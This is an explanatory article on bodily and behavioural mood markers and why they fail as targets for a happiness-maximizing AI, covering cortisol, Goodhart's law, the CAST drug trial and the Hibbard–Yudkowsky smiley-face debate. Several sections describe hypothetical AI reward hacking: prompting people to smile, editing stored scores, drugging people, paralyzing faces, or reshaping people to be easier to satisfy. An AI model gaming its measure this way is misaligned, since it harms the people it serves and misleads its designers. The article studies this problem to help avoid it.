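# Bodily and behavioral signs of mood as targets for an AI that maximizes happiness

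## What mood markers are and what they are meant to measure

Mood markers are bodily and behavioral signs from which researchers, doctors and companies infer how a person feels without asking. They include the level of a stress hormone in saliva, the spacing of heartbeats, facial expressions, the tone of a voice or text message, and the movement and screen use that a phone records. Psychologists use them to check whether an exercise or therapy made people happier, and makers of watches and apps use them to estimate stress or mood.

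A happiness optimizer is an AI system that picks its actions to maximize some measure of human happiness. It cannot observe happiness directly, so its designers have to give it a number to maximize, and a mood marker that updates all day without bothering anyone is a tempting choice. Whether maximizing that number would make anyone's life feel better depends on how closely the marker follows feeling and what else can change it. Answering either question requires some agreement about what the feeling is and how to measure it.

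### Affect and experienced wellbeing

Psychologists use the word "affect" for felt mood and emotion. James Russell, in *Core affect and the psychological construction of emotion* (2003), described its simplest form as feeling good or bad, energized or enervated. The first scale, valence, runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and the second, arousal, runs from calm to activated. Excitement, for example, is pleasant like contentment but high in arousal like terror.

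Anyone who wants people to be happy cares mainly about valence (how pleasant an emotion is), but a bodily signal may reflect only arousal (how intense it is). Yetton, Revord and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive and Physiological Measures in Well-Being Science*, describe a long debate over whether heart, skin and breathing reflect only arousal or valence as well. If a signal reflects only arousal, an optimizer that relies on it cannot distinguish excitement at a party from fear during a near miss on the motorway.

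Russell added that many causes, inside and outside the body, influence these states, and that people have no direct access to the causal links. A woman can know that she feels low but be wrong about why, so her report of the feeling deserves more trust than her explanation of it.

Experienced wellbeing is how good or bad a person's life feels from moment to moment. The US National Research Council's *Subjective Well-Being* (2013) treats it, in the narrowest sense, as the series of a person's momentary affective states, but allows that it may also include sensations such as pain, or a sense of purpose. Life satisfaction is a person's judgment of their life as a whole. Research on major life events that the council cites found that the two could move in opposite directions after the birth of a child.

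Since the 1960s, studies have repeatedly found that positive and negative affect are partly independent, so experienced wellbeing doesn't quite fit on a single scale from misery to joy. A person can be high on both or low on both, and one activity can produce both at once. How independent they are seems to depend on who is answering and what the questions are. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, reanalyzed several mood diaries and computed each person's correlation between positive and negative feeling over time. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall in perfect step, −1 that one rises exactly as the other falls, and 0 that they have no linear relation.) The average was 0.05, close to zero, among people with personality disorders who rated their mood daily for about three months.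 It was −0.58 among people about to start a course of mindfulness therapy. The two studies used different lists of feelings, which probably explains part of the gap. Either way, an AI that added cheerful moments to someone's day might not reduce their worry.

### Experience sampling as the yardstick

The obvious way to find out how people feel is to ask them, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. People report a feeling when asked about this moment, but rely on a general impression of how things have been going when asked about the past month. The National Research Council warns that answers about the longer period come to resemble a life evaluation. The OECD (2025) likewise says in its guidelines for national statistics offices that the most accurate measures of affect use a short recall period, such as 24 hours.

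Experience sampling asks people several times a day how they feel at that moment. *New developments in Experience Sampling Methodology* (Tuerlinckx, Kuppens and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. A phone app sends prompts at partly random times within set windows, typically for a week or more, and at each prompt the person answers a few short questions about feelings, thoughts or surroundings. The mindfulness study gave participants digital wristwatches that went off at a random moment in each of ten 90-minute blocks between 7:30 in the morning and 10:30 at night, for up to 60 readings per person over six days. In another of the diaries that Fisher and colleagues used, participants received text messages four times a day for 30 days, each linking to sliders that ran from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("as much as possible").

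The average of such readings estimates a person's experienced wellbeing over the period. Their sequence shows when it rose and fell, and researchers can compare that with a marker recorded at the same moments. People answer on the spot, which leaves little room for memory to distort their answers. Tuerlinckx and colleagues call the method the gold standard for following people through daily life, and the philosopher Michael Plant calls it the gold standard for measuring happiness (Plant (2019), in *The measurement of wellbeing*). Plant argues that no measure ranks above it because happiness is subjective, so no outside instrument can check the reports. Researchers can only test whether the reports fit what one would expect, for instance whether people who report more happiness also smile more and strike their friends as happier.

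The ratings used as the gold standard contain random error themselves. One research group estimated this error by repeating a question at the end of the same survey, and put it at 27 percent of the total variation. Another group applied a statistical model to the same data and estimated 30 to 50 percent. In standard measurement theory, even a marker that tracked feeling perfectly would correlate with the ratings only at the square root of the share of variation that is not error. That maximum is about 0.85 with 27 percent error and about 0.71 with 50 percent. Rating error therefore explains some of the gap between a marker and the ratings, but it can't explain a correlation as low as 0.1 or 0.2.

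Prompts hours apart also miss changes in mood. When researchers asked participants to draw the course of their mood between prompts, the drawings showed roughly one peak or valley a day that the prompts had missed. Asking more often would help, but people tire of it, answer carelessly and drop out. This burden is also why researchers have rarely run experience sampling on a representative sample of a population, as the National Research Council noted. In a common substitute, the day reconstruction method, people use a diary to divide the previous day into parts and rate each one. Plant reports that it gives comparable results, though it takes about 40 minutes to fill in.

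### The markers and why people want them

A marker, in the sense used from here on, is a measurable bodily or behavioral sign that someone uses to infer affect without asking the person. Five families of them get most of the attention:

- Cortisol: laboratories measure the concentration of this hormone, which the adrenal glands release, in saliva, blood or hair.
- Heart-rate variability: a chest strap, electrode or watch records how much the time between successive heartbeats varies.
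- Facial expressions: a trained observer, or software working from video, records which muscles of the face move.
- Voice and text sentiment: software scores how positive a person's speech sounds or their writing reads.
- Smartphone traces: the phone logs location, movement, typing and screen use in the background, a practice known as passive sensing.

Mood markers are appealing partly because a watch or phone can collect data continuously without interrupting its owner, whereas surveys may buzz people ten times a day for a week. They are also cheap, since people have often bought the device already. Researchers tend to stress a third advantage, that markers may avoid the biases of questionnaires. People shade their answers, often toward looking happier than they are, and sex and culture affect how they answer. Yetton and colleagues recount how this led to a search for "objective" measures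 of happiness, including Facebook status updates and the Duchenne smile, which involves the muscles around the eyes as well as the mouth. Physiology looked better still, because most people cannot adjust their own hormones or skin temperature to please an experimenter. Whether a marker can correct what people say about themselves is disputed. In Yetton and colleagues' own study, questionnaires picked up the effect of a writing exercise that physiological recordings missed, and they advise against preferring markers across the board.

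A marker that is hard to fake guards against a person who wants to seem happy. It may not guard against an AI that optimizes the marker's reading, because the AI acts on the person and may be able to change the reading in ways the person can't.

A target is a quantity that a system earns reward for raising or lowering. An outside cause is anything, other than a change in how the person feels, that moves a marker. A photographer who says "cheese" is an outside cause of smiling, and a flight of stairs is an outside cause of a racing heart. Outside causes are a nuisance for psychologists observing a marker, who can reduce them with good study design, but a system whose target is the marker can use any of them to earn reward without changing how the person feels.

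### Differences between people and changes within one person

A correlation between a marker and happiness can be between-person or within-person. A between-person association means that people with higher values of the marker feel better, on average, than people with lower values. A within-person association means that a person feels better than usual when their own marker is higher than usual. Most people assume a study has shown a within-person association when it has shown only a between-person one.

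The two can have opposite signs. In this invented example, three people each record how many messages they sent on two days and how they felt each day on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Quieter day | Busier day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 messages, mood 5 | 20 messages, mood 4 | 15 messages, mood 4.5 |
| Ben | 30 messages, mood 7 | 40 messages, mood 6 | 35 messages, mood 6.5 |
| Chloe | 50 messages, mood 9 | 60 messages, mood 8 | 55 messages, mood 8.5 |

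The last column shows that people who send more messages are happier. Chloe, for example, has many friends, writes to them constantly and enjoys her life. Within each row, however, the relation reverses, because all three people felt worse on the day they sent more messages. An analyst who pooled the six readings would find a correlation of +0.83 and might conclude that messaging is a sign of good mood, which is false for every person in the table.

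An optimizer that looks after Ana can only change her days, not turn her into Chloe, so it needs to know how Ana's messaging relates to her own mood from day to day. If it has learned from data pooled across people, it will coax her into sending more messages and score the result as an improvement, even though her days have so far been worse when she sent more.

The same pattern appears in real data. Fisher and colleagues borrow an example from typing. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have more practice, yet any one typist makes more mistakes when going faster. Their own analysis found smaller differences between the two kinds of correlation, but these were still large enough to matter. In the 30-day text-message diary, which covered 78 people with and without anxiety or depression, depressed mood and loss of pleasure had an average correlation of 0.75 across people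 but only 0.47 within a person. The within-person correlations also varied widely, typically from about 0.25 to 0.7. Fear and avoidance were more weakly linked, and *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* notes that a few people avoided less when they were more afraid. So even an average of within-person associations may be a poor guide to Ana.

Within-person data can rule out explanations based on stable differences between people. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, explain that anything fixed about a person, such as age, childhood or a settled temperament, can create a between-person association but cannot explain why that person differed from one day to the next. Within-person data cannot rule out causes that change from day to day. In their example, people may be both more talkative and happier on days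 when they go to a party, and the party alone may account for the happiness. Making someone talk more at home would then not make them happier.

Similarly, Ana may message friends because she has had bad news. If an optimizer correctly learned her within-person pattern and therefore discouraged her from messaging, it would not change the bad news and would cut her off from friends who might have helped.

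Only an experiment settles such a question directly. Rohrer and Murayama point out that a randomized trial across many people can estimate the average effect of an action even without following anyone over time. For one individual, the closest approach is an n-of-1 trial (Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues, 2020, *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry*), in which researchers switch the person between treatment and placebo in random order, ideally several times, and compare the periods. A happiness optimizer could run such trials on its users continually. But if it records only the marker, it will learn only which actions change the marker, and it won't be able to distinguish an action that changes the marker through an outside cause from one that makes Ana feel better.

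## Why a sign of happiness can fail as a goal

Suppose an optimizer earns reward for raising some marker M, while its designers care about W, the experienced wellbeing of the people it looks after. The case for expecting trouble rests on four premises:

1. When nobody is trying to change the marker, M tends to be higher when W is higher.
2. Outside causes also move M.
3. The optimizer can act on some of those outside causes.
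4. Its reward depends on M alone.

If all four hold, the optimizer will use an outside cause wherever that is the easier way to raise M. M then rises while W stays the same, or falls if the outside cause also hurts people.

This can happen even when the AI isn't malicious and M is a good marker. For example, if Ana works at a reception desk under a camera that scores her smiles, an AI could raise her score by shortening her shifts or by flashing a reminder on her screen to smile. Shorter shifts cost the company money, while the reminder costs almost nothing, so if both earn the same reward, the AI will flash the reminder. After a week of smiling on command at rude customers, Ana may feel worse than before.

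The first premise is the reason anyone would choose M, but it is not a safeguard, because it only describes how M and W vary while people live as they ordinarily do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, states that a positive correlation between a proxy and a goal does not establish that the policy with the highest expected value of the proxy also has the highest expected value of the goal. The paper adds that proxies do not always turn harmful, since the result depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. Whether a given marker makes a bad target is therefore partly an empirical question, which depends on whether the system can easily produce the marker without making people happier.

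### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Doctors ran into this problem long before AI designers did. A surrogate is a measure that researchers use in place of an outcome to judge whether an intervention worked. Clinical trials use surrogates because the outcome that matters, often death, can take years to occur, whereas blood pressure changes within weeks.

The best-known failure involves irregular heartbeats. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, which can make the left ventricle contract before it has filled. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, which retells the case, these extra beats worried doctors because the heart pumps too little blood and the beats can turn into fibrillation, an often fatal quivering. Patients with more extra beats were more likely to die of heart trouble. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats,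 so it seemed obvious that they would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this on people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. It randomized only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs improved the surrogate in everyone who received them. In the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug died over an average of ten months (8.3 percent), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the risk of dying from an arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, was 3.6 times as high on the drugs. A surrogate that misleads in one group of patients may not mislead in another, and the same review argues that doctors later applied the result too broadly, to patients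 with other heart conditions whom the trial had never studied.

Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a situation in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a demanding test for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). The test requires that once researchers know how a patient's surrogate has changed over time, knowing which treatment the patient received tells them nothing more about the outcome. The heart drugs failed this test because they killed people in some way that the count of extra beats did not reflect.

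Ana's watch might record the same heart data on an evening with friends as on an evening after she takes a pill that slows the heart. If she felt better with her friends, the heart data fail Prentice's criterion for that pill. They might still pass it for an exercise program, because the criterion applies to a surrogate paired with a particular treatment. Drug companies can check one treatment at a time, but an optimizer that searches through thousands of possible actions needs a surrogate that passes for all of them, including actions nobody has tried.

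*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele suggested for spotting a misleading surrogate. One is whether the treatment might harm people by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as the smile reminder does when it wears Ana out. Another is whether confounding might explain the association, as when a party makes people both talkative and happy. The third is whether the treatment might move the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate matters. For example, cheerful, active people might walk more when an app reminds them to, while the people whose mood a walk would lift ignore the reminders, so the step count would rise without anyone feeling better.

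A further weakness of mood markers such as smiles and heart rhythms is that they are mostly effects of how people feel, so changing them directly usually leaves the feelings unchanged. Many medical surrogates don't have this weakness. High blood pressure, for example, helps cause strokes, so there is some reason to expect that lowering it will prevent them.

### Choosing the option with the best reading

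Outside medicine, the general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. People usually quote it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms covered by this slogan, some of which do far more damage than others.

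The mildest of these failures is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of intelligent agents, gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best players. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

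A small model shows how large the effect can be. Let

M = rW + sU, with s² = 1 − r²

where U lumps together all the outside causes. W and U are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The condition on s gives M the same scale and makes r the correlation between M and W.

Suppose an AI draws up 1,000 plans for Ana's day, knows what M each would produce, and picks the plan with the highest M. The largest of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so that is the expected gain in M. The expected gain in W is only 3.24r.

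If r is 0.3, W rises by 0.97 standard deviations. A plan at that level beats about 83 percent of the alternatives, which is quite good for a weak correlation, but roughly one time in six the chosen plan will be worse for Ana than an average one. If r is 0.026, a figure from research on heart-rate variability, W rises by only 0.08 standard deviations, and the AI does barely better than if it had chosen a plan at random. To raise W by one full standard deviation at that correlation, it would need a plan whose M lay 38 standard deviations above average, and no list of plans that anyone could write would contain one.

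*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, because a Bayesian can discount the reading and expect 0.97 instead of 3.24. The discount prevents disappointment, but if all 1,000 readings are equally noisy, it doesn't change their ranking, so the AI picks the same plan and Ana's day is no better.

In this model, selecting on M never makes Ana worse off on average, because the bell curves make extreme errors very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values. Pushing the measure too far may be useless for the goal (weak Goodhart) or harmful to it (strong Goodhart). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise describes a progression from useful to useless to harmful as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme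 values of the goal. Mood markers can have errors of this kind. A loose chest strap can produce a heart reading more extreme than any mood could, so a system that picks the highest of a million readings may mostly pick readings from loose straps.

Extremal Goodhart arises when optimization pushes people outside the range in which anyone observed the relationship between the sign and happiness. If an optimizer's data come from ordinary lives, they don't show what happens outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's limit. Similarly, a resting pulse of 60 may be a better sign than one of 80, but a pulse of 30 often means that the person needs to see a cardiologist. *Embedded Agency* notes that this failure is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behavior changes abruptly.

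### Acting on the outside causes

So far the AI has only chosen among plans, but causal Goodhart occurs when it intervenes. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish interventions by where they fall in the chain of causes. A visit from a friend makes Ana smile and feel good, so an AI that arranges visits raises both her smile score and her mood. The score may then be a worse guide to the next decision, because the remaining variation in her smiles comes from other things. The on-screen reminder acts later in the chain, on her facial muscles, and raises the score without first improving her mood. Later still, the AI could edit the stored score without changing either her smile or her mood.

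Something similar can happen when developers train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

The cost of each route decides which one an optimizer takes. Suppose that raising W by one unit costs c_W and raising U by one unit costs c_U, at the same rate however much it buys. A dollar spent on W raises M by r/c_W, and a dollar spent on U raises it by s/c_U. The system therefore works on W only if

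c_W / c_U < r / s

At r = 0.3, s is about 0.95 and r/s is about 0.31. The system will therefore make a real improvement in Ana's life only if a unit of it takes less than about 31 percent of the resources that a unit of outside cause takes. At r = 0.026, the threshold falls to about 2.6 percent. A unit of each raises the sign equally only when r reaches 0.71. Even then, making someone's life go better usually takes far more resources than a reminder to smile.

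Now suppose that each unit of the outside cause, U, lowers W by d units as a side effect. The table shows what one unit of effort achieves at r = 0.3 when a unit of W takes as much effort as a unit of U.

| What the system does | Change in M | Change in W |
|---|---|---|
| Works on W | +0.30 | +1.0 |
| Works on U, no side effect | +0.95 | 0 |
| Works on U, d = 0.5 | +0.80 | −0.5 |
| Works on U, d = 2 | +0.35 | −2.0 |

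In the last row, Ana's wellbeing falls by two standard deviations, and the system still chooses that over helping her because 0.35 is more than 0.30. It switches to helping her only when d exceeds about 2.2. The harm does lower M, but at r = 0.3 the reduction is smaller than the direct gain from U.

Assuming constant costs might make the system more single-minded than a real one. If each further unit is harder to achieve than the last, the system will raise both W and U. If their costs are equal and rise as the square of the amount, and there is no side effect, it would put r² of its spending, or 9 percent, into Ana's actual wellbeing. That would do some good, but a side effect that lowered W by more than about 0.35 units per unit of U would outweigh it.

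The model also understates how badly a sign can fail as a goal. The weight s reflects only the outside causes that varied in the data used to calculate the correlation r. If nobody in the study held a photograph of a smiling stranger up to the camera, we could not tell from even a correlation of 0.9 that doing so would raise the score. Manheim and Garrabrant place such cases under the "cobra effect", named after a perhaps apocryphal story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. An agent with an incentive to raise the metric looks for a cause that the people who set the incentive ignored or had never seen vary.

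This argument depends on the third premise, that the system can reach the outside causes, so limiting what the system can do may help more than improving the marker. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general version of this. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail. But at any level of detail, there is some proxy that a sufficiently constrained agent can maximize and do better than the status quo. An app that can only suggest walks and phone calls to friends might do people some good even with a mediocre marker, but the same marker would be a much riskier target for a system that could also adjust their medication.

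### When the marker and the person disagree

In the argument, people can report W, and M is what goes wrong. Perhaps the reverse is sometimes true, and what looks like the effect of an outside cause is a feeling that the person failed to report.

The economists Blanchflower and Bryson come close to this view when they propose pulse as an objective measure of wellbeing, partly because self-reports can be unreliable. In large British health surveys, pulse was higher among the unemployed, the widowed and people on low incomes, much as unhappiness is. Among about 9,000 people born in the same week of 1958, pulse at age 42 predicted wellbeing a decade or more later, even after the economists allowed for earlier wellbeing and body weight. They also report an r² of 0.66 between pulse and scores on an unhappiness questionnaire. That would be a correlation of 0.81, which is about the highest that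 random error in people's ratings would allow, so it most likely describes averages across groups of people rather than individuals.

Their evidence against self-report includes a study of high blood pressure. The study found no link with income when people reported whether they had the condition, but measurements showed that poorer people were clearly more likely to have it. This shows that people can be wrong about their bodies. It is weaker evidence that they are wrong about their feelings, because people usually can't feel high blood pressure but can feel a bad mood.

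A harder case is people who say they feel calm during a stressful task while their hearts race and their palms sweat, a pattern psychologists call repressive coping. If they feel tense and won't admit it, their physical signs are a better guide to their mood than their report. But they may be physically aroused without feeling bad, and then the report is correct. Pulse can't distinguish these possibilities, because excitement and fear both raise it. That would take other evidence, such as what these people say when they have no reason to look composed.

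The second premise holds even if people often misreport their feelings, because it requires only that pulse has causes besides feeling. Blanchflower and Bryson's results contain several. Smokers, drinkers and heavier people had faster pulses. Pulse also fell steadily with age, whereas mental health did not follow that pattern. Rejecting the premise would mean believing that anyone whose pulse slows must be feeling better, including someone who is merely getting older. Blanchflower and Bryson don't claim this. They recommend pulse as a measure for researchers, health professionals and people who want to monitor their own health.

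Self-report is also open to doubt, so asking people directly how happy they are would not solve the problem. A system rewarded for high ratings could pester or flatter people into giving them, so the four premises apply to questionnaires as well.

### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiley faces

A designer might hope to avoid the fourth premise by rewarding the system for happiness itself, as judged by a recognizer that can tell happiness from an imitation. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published a plan of this kind in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness reinforces the machines' behavior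 and unhappiness discourages it. Hibbard did see a danger in crude targets, since a machine that maximized average happiness might earn reward when unhappy people died. He therefore took as his model a mother who values each child and gives her energy where it is needed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist then at the Singularity Institute, objected in 2003 that a machine built to maximize signs of happiness would be satisfied by a euphoria drug or by huge numbers of microscopic mannequins. The machine would seem to work until it had the power to make them. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he wanted to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but that this never led him to consider "giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording".

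The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky used Hibbard's plan as an example of technical failure in a draft book chapter. He asked whether a network that had learned to recognize smiling faces would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face the same way. If so, a powerful enough AI might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this a contradiction because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. He added in an email that such a capable machine would "certainly not be fooled".

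Yudkowsky (2006) answered, also by email, that the outcome looks foolish only by comparison with what the programmers wanted. Six days later, he distinguished telling two things apart from sorting them into the categories that a person has in mind. Any superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a smiling woman. But suppose it was trained on photographs of smiles, labeled positive, and photographs of dogs, cats, boats and cars, labeled negative. A rule that counts only human smiles as positive fits all of these examples, but so does a rule that also counts tiny smiley faces, because the examples include no smiley faces. Which rule the system learns depends on how it generalizes, and Yudkowsky argued that extra computing power does not make it generalize as its designers would.

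Hibbard (2006) responded that people agree on most classifications, which is how they understand one another. A sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people will learn their consensus, and people clearly agree that a smiley face is not a human being.

Later developments favor Hibbard on recognition. The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, describes one model that learned which emotions video clips evoke in people and another that learned to rate how pleasant a described situation would be. Today's chatbots can easily explain why a drawing of a smile is not a happy person. But a recognizer might still fail if an optimizer searched for its mistakes, because the search would lead to the cases that nobody thought to label.

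Yudkowsky, though, grants Hibbard a perfect smile recognizer in his strongest reply. In *Magical Categories*, a weak AI with such a recognizer behaves well because it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it wires human faces into permanent smiles. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a similar example in which an AI paralyzes people's facial muscles. The recognizer is correct that these are smiles on human faces, so the mistake lies in rewarding smiles.

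Hibbard's example of his wife's voice doesn't help with this, because he cares about her and not only about the sound. A machine might understand that a wired smile isn't happiness, but that understanding changes its behavior only if its reward depends on the difference. Adding voices and body language would make happiness harder to fake, but they are also only markers. Hibbard's recognizer would therefore make M more accurate, but the fourth premise would still hold.

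By 2004 Hibbard had revised his plan so that the machine would keep relearning what counts as happiness, with people's agreement as the reinforcement. Yudkowsky replied that the machine might then build tiny speakers that chirped their agreement. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different mistake. He wrote that an AI rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He declared the smiley-face argument moot, though he still thought it was wrong. The problem he conceded isn't limited to signs of happiness, because an AI could modify people this way even if it measured satisfaction perfectly.

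### Whether rewarding smiles produces a desire for smiles

The alignment researcher Alex Turner doubts both men's assumption that a system rewarded for smiles would pursue smiles. Turner imagines someone who watches a learning AI through a webcam and presses a button whenever its activities make them smile. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the behavior. People commonly predict that the AI will come to value smiles and eventually paralyze the person's face into one. Turner regards this as a speculative claim about what happens inside the system. Training might produce a loose collection of habits, such as telling a joke when someone is nearby, rather than a single desire for smiles. Turner suspects that something would go wrong even then.

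Other researchers have replied that training favors compact solutions, and that a general ability to plan plus a few simple goals is more compact than a long list of habits. On this view, the habits would merge into larger goals as the system became more capable. Some also say they never thought the paralyzed smile was likely, but raise it because nobody knows how to rule out that outcome or one that is equally bad and harder to foresee.

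If Turner is right, the argument applies most directly to a system that predicts M for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, as in the model above. A system that learned from reward might never search for the easiest way to raise M, but it could still find an easy way by chance. If a reminder to smile happens to raise Ana's score during training, the reward will strengthen whatever produced the reminder, and she will get more reminders whether or not the system has any goals.

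## Cortisol

Cortisol is popularly known as the stress hormone, so an AI that used it to measure happiness would be rewarded for lowering it. Several drugs lower cortisol within hours, which has allowed researchers to give them to volunteers, put the volunteers under stress and ask how they feel. These experiments test cortisol as a marker of mood more directly than correlations can.

### How the body releases cortisol

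Cortisol is the last of three hormones that the body releases in sequence when a person faces a threat or challenge. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, releases corticotropin-releasing hormone, which makes the pituitary gland just below it release adrenocorticotropic hormone (ACTH) into the blood. ACTH then makes the adrenal glands, above the kidneys, release cortisol. Researchers call this chain the hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal (HPA) axis. Cortisol helps the body meet the extra demand for energy. It also acts on the brain and the pituitary to slow the release of the other two hormones.

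*The Combined Dexamethasone/TSST Paradigm* (Andrews, D'Aguiar and Pruessner, 2012) describes how cortisol typically peaks 20 to 30 minutes after a stressful task begins and returns to its earlier level within about an hour. By contrast, the sympathetic nervous system, which releases adrenaline and noradrenaline, raises heart rate and blood pressure within seconds. People can feel their hearts pound, but Andrews and colleagues know of no sensation that accompanies a change in cortisol.

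Cortisol also rises and falls every day without any stress. It usually climbs for about half an hour after waking and then declines until night. *Diurnal cortisol and mental well-being in middle and older age* (Stafford, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2017) reports average early-morning levels of 20 to 23 nanomoles per liter of saliva in three groups of British adults. At nine or ten at night, the typical level was about 2.3.

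A saliva sample reflects cortisol at roughly the time it is taken, so it suits questions about the past hour but is a poor guide to a person's usual level. In one group studied by Stafford and colleagues, only about a third of the variation in evening cortisol carried over from one day to the next. Hair grows about a centimeter a month and takes up cortisol as it grows, so the three centimeters nearest the scalp reflect total exposure over the past three months, though they can't show which days were bad. In *Longitudinal associations between well-being, hair cortisol, and self-reported health*, Lawes and Eid (2024) call hair the gold standard for long-term cortisol output.

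### Cortisol, stress and unhappiness

The standard way to raise cortisol in a laboratory is the Trier Social Stress Test. *The effects of suppressing the biological stress systems on social threat-assessment* (Ali, Cooperman and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure. Volunteers get ten minutes to prepare for a mock job interview. They then speak for five minutes in front of a man and a woman introduced as behavioral experts, and do five minutes of mental arithmetic. The two are actors who barely respond and keep their faces neutral throughout.

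An audience seems to raise cortisol more than effort does. *Stress-Induced Cortisol Level Elevations Are Associated With Reduced Negative Affect After Stress* (Het, Schoofs and colleagues, 2012) compared the test with a version in which people gave a speech and did arithmetic alone in a room. The solo version made similar mental and physical demands but didn't raise cortisol. Lawes and Eid likewise describe the cortisol system as especially sensitive to uncontrollable situations, unfamiliar challenges and the judgment of others.

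Cortisol therefore rises in response to certain kinds of stress, and even those don't always make people unhappy overall. A woman giving a toast at her sister's wedding faces an unfamiliar task and a hundred people judging her, but she may remember the day as one of the best of her year. A lonely Sunday at home, with no audience and nothing new, could easily leave her with less cortisol and a worse mood.

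Cortisol and bad feeling often rise together on average, which helps explain why people confuse them. Het and colleagues recount an experiment in which volunteers gave a stressful speech on one day and watched a funny video on another. Both cortisol and negative feeling went up on the day of the speech and down on the day of the video. But the people whose cortisol rose most did not reliably feel the worst.

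Some of this mismatch comes from timing, because people feel stressed before their cortisol peaks. When another research group allowed for the delay, feelings during the Trier test correlated with later cortisol at about 0.5, a respectable figure for any mood marker. However, the group studied a single acute stressor and took frequent saliva samples around a known starting time, which an ordinary day doesn't have.

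### How closely cortisol tracks mood in daily life

Early evidence linking cortisol to mood looked promising but was mixed. The psychologist Andrew Steptoe and colleagues found that people with more positive affect had lower cortisol in their saliva. Other groups linked positive affect to lower cortisol after waking and to a steeper decline over the day. But some studies of younger adults found no link, and the studies of older people were small, with fewer than 200 participants each.

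Stafford and colleagues pooled four long-running British studies to test whether cortisol is related to wellbeing. They had cortisol samples from people aged 44 to 82 and scores on a 14-item wellbeing questionnaire. In three of the studies, people filled in the questionnaire about seven years after giving the samples. Among 7,515 people, morning cortisol had practically no relation to wellbeing. Only evening cortisol, which two of the studies had measured, showed a hint of a link. People one standard deviation higher in evening cortisol scored about half a point lower on a scale from 14 to 70. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from one point lower to slightly higher, so the true difference could be zero. The estimated difference shrank to about 0.3 points once the researchers allowed for body weight, smoking and social class.

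These results are a weak test of cortisol as a mood marker. One or two days of saliva samples are a poor measure of a person's usual level, and the questionnaire covered relationships and functioning as well as feelings, over two weeks rather than at a given moment. Correcting for the unreliable samples roughly tripled the evening difference, but only to 0.17 standard deviations. The results also come entirely from comparing different people, not from following one person over time.

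Lawes and Eid's study comes much closer to what an optimizer would need. They followed 726 Germans for a year. Most had registered as jobseekers because they expected to be laid off. Participants cut and mailed in samples of their hair every three months. On one day each month, their phones prompted them at six random times to rate the statement "In the moment I feel happy" from 1 to 5.

The correlation between hair cortisol and momentary happiness was 0.05 between people and 0.05 within a person over time. Both correlations are small enough to be chance, and both have the wrong sign, since greater happiness went with very slightly more cortisol. Cortisol was no better an indicator of life satisfaction. When Lawes and Eid reanalyzed only the pandemic-era participants, they found a correlation of −0.16 between cortisol and life satisfaction, but this was one of very few exceptions among many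 tests.

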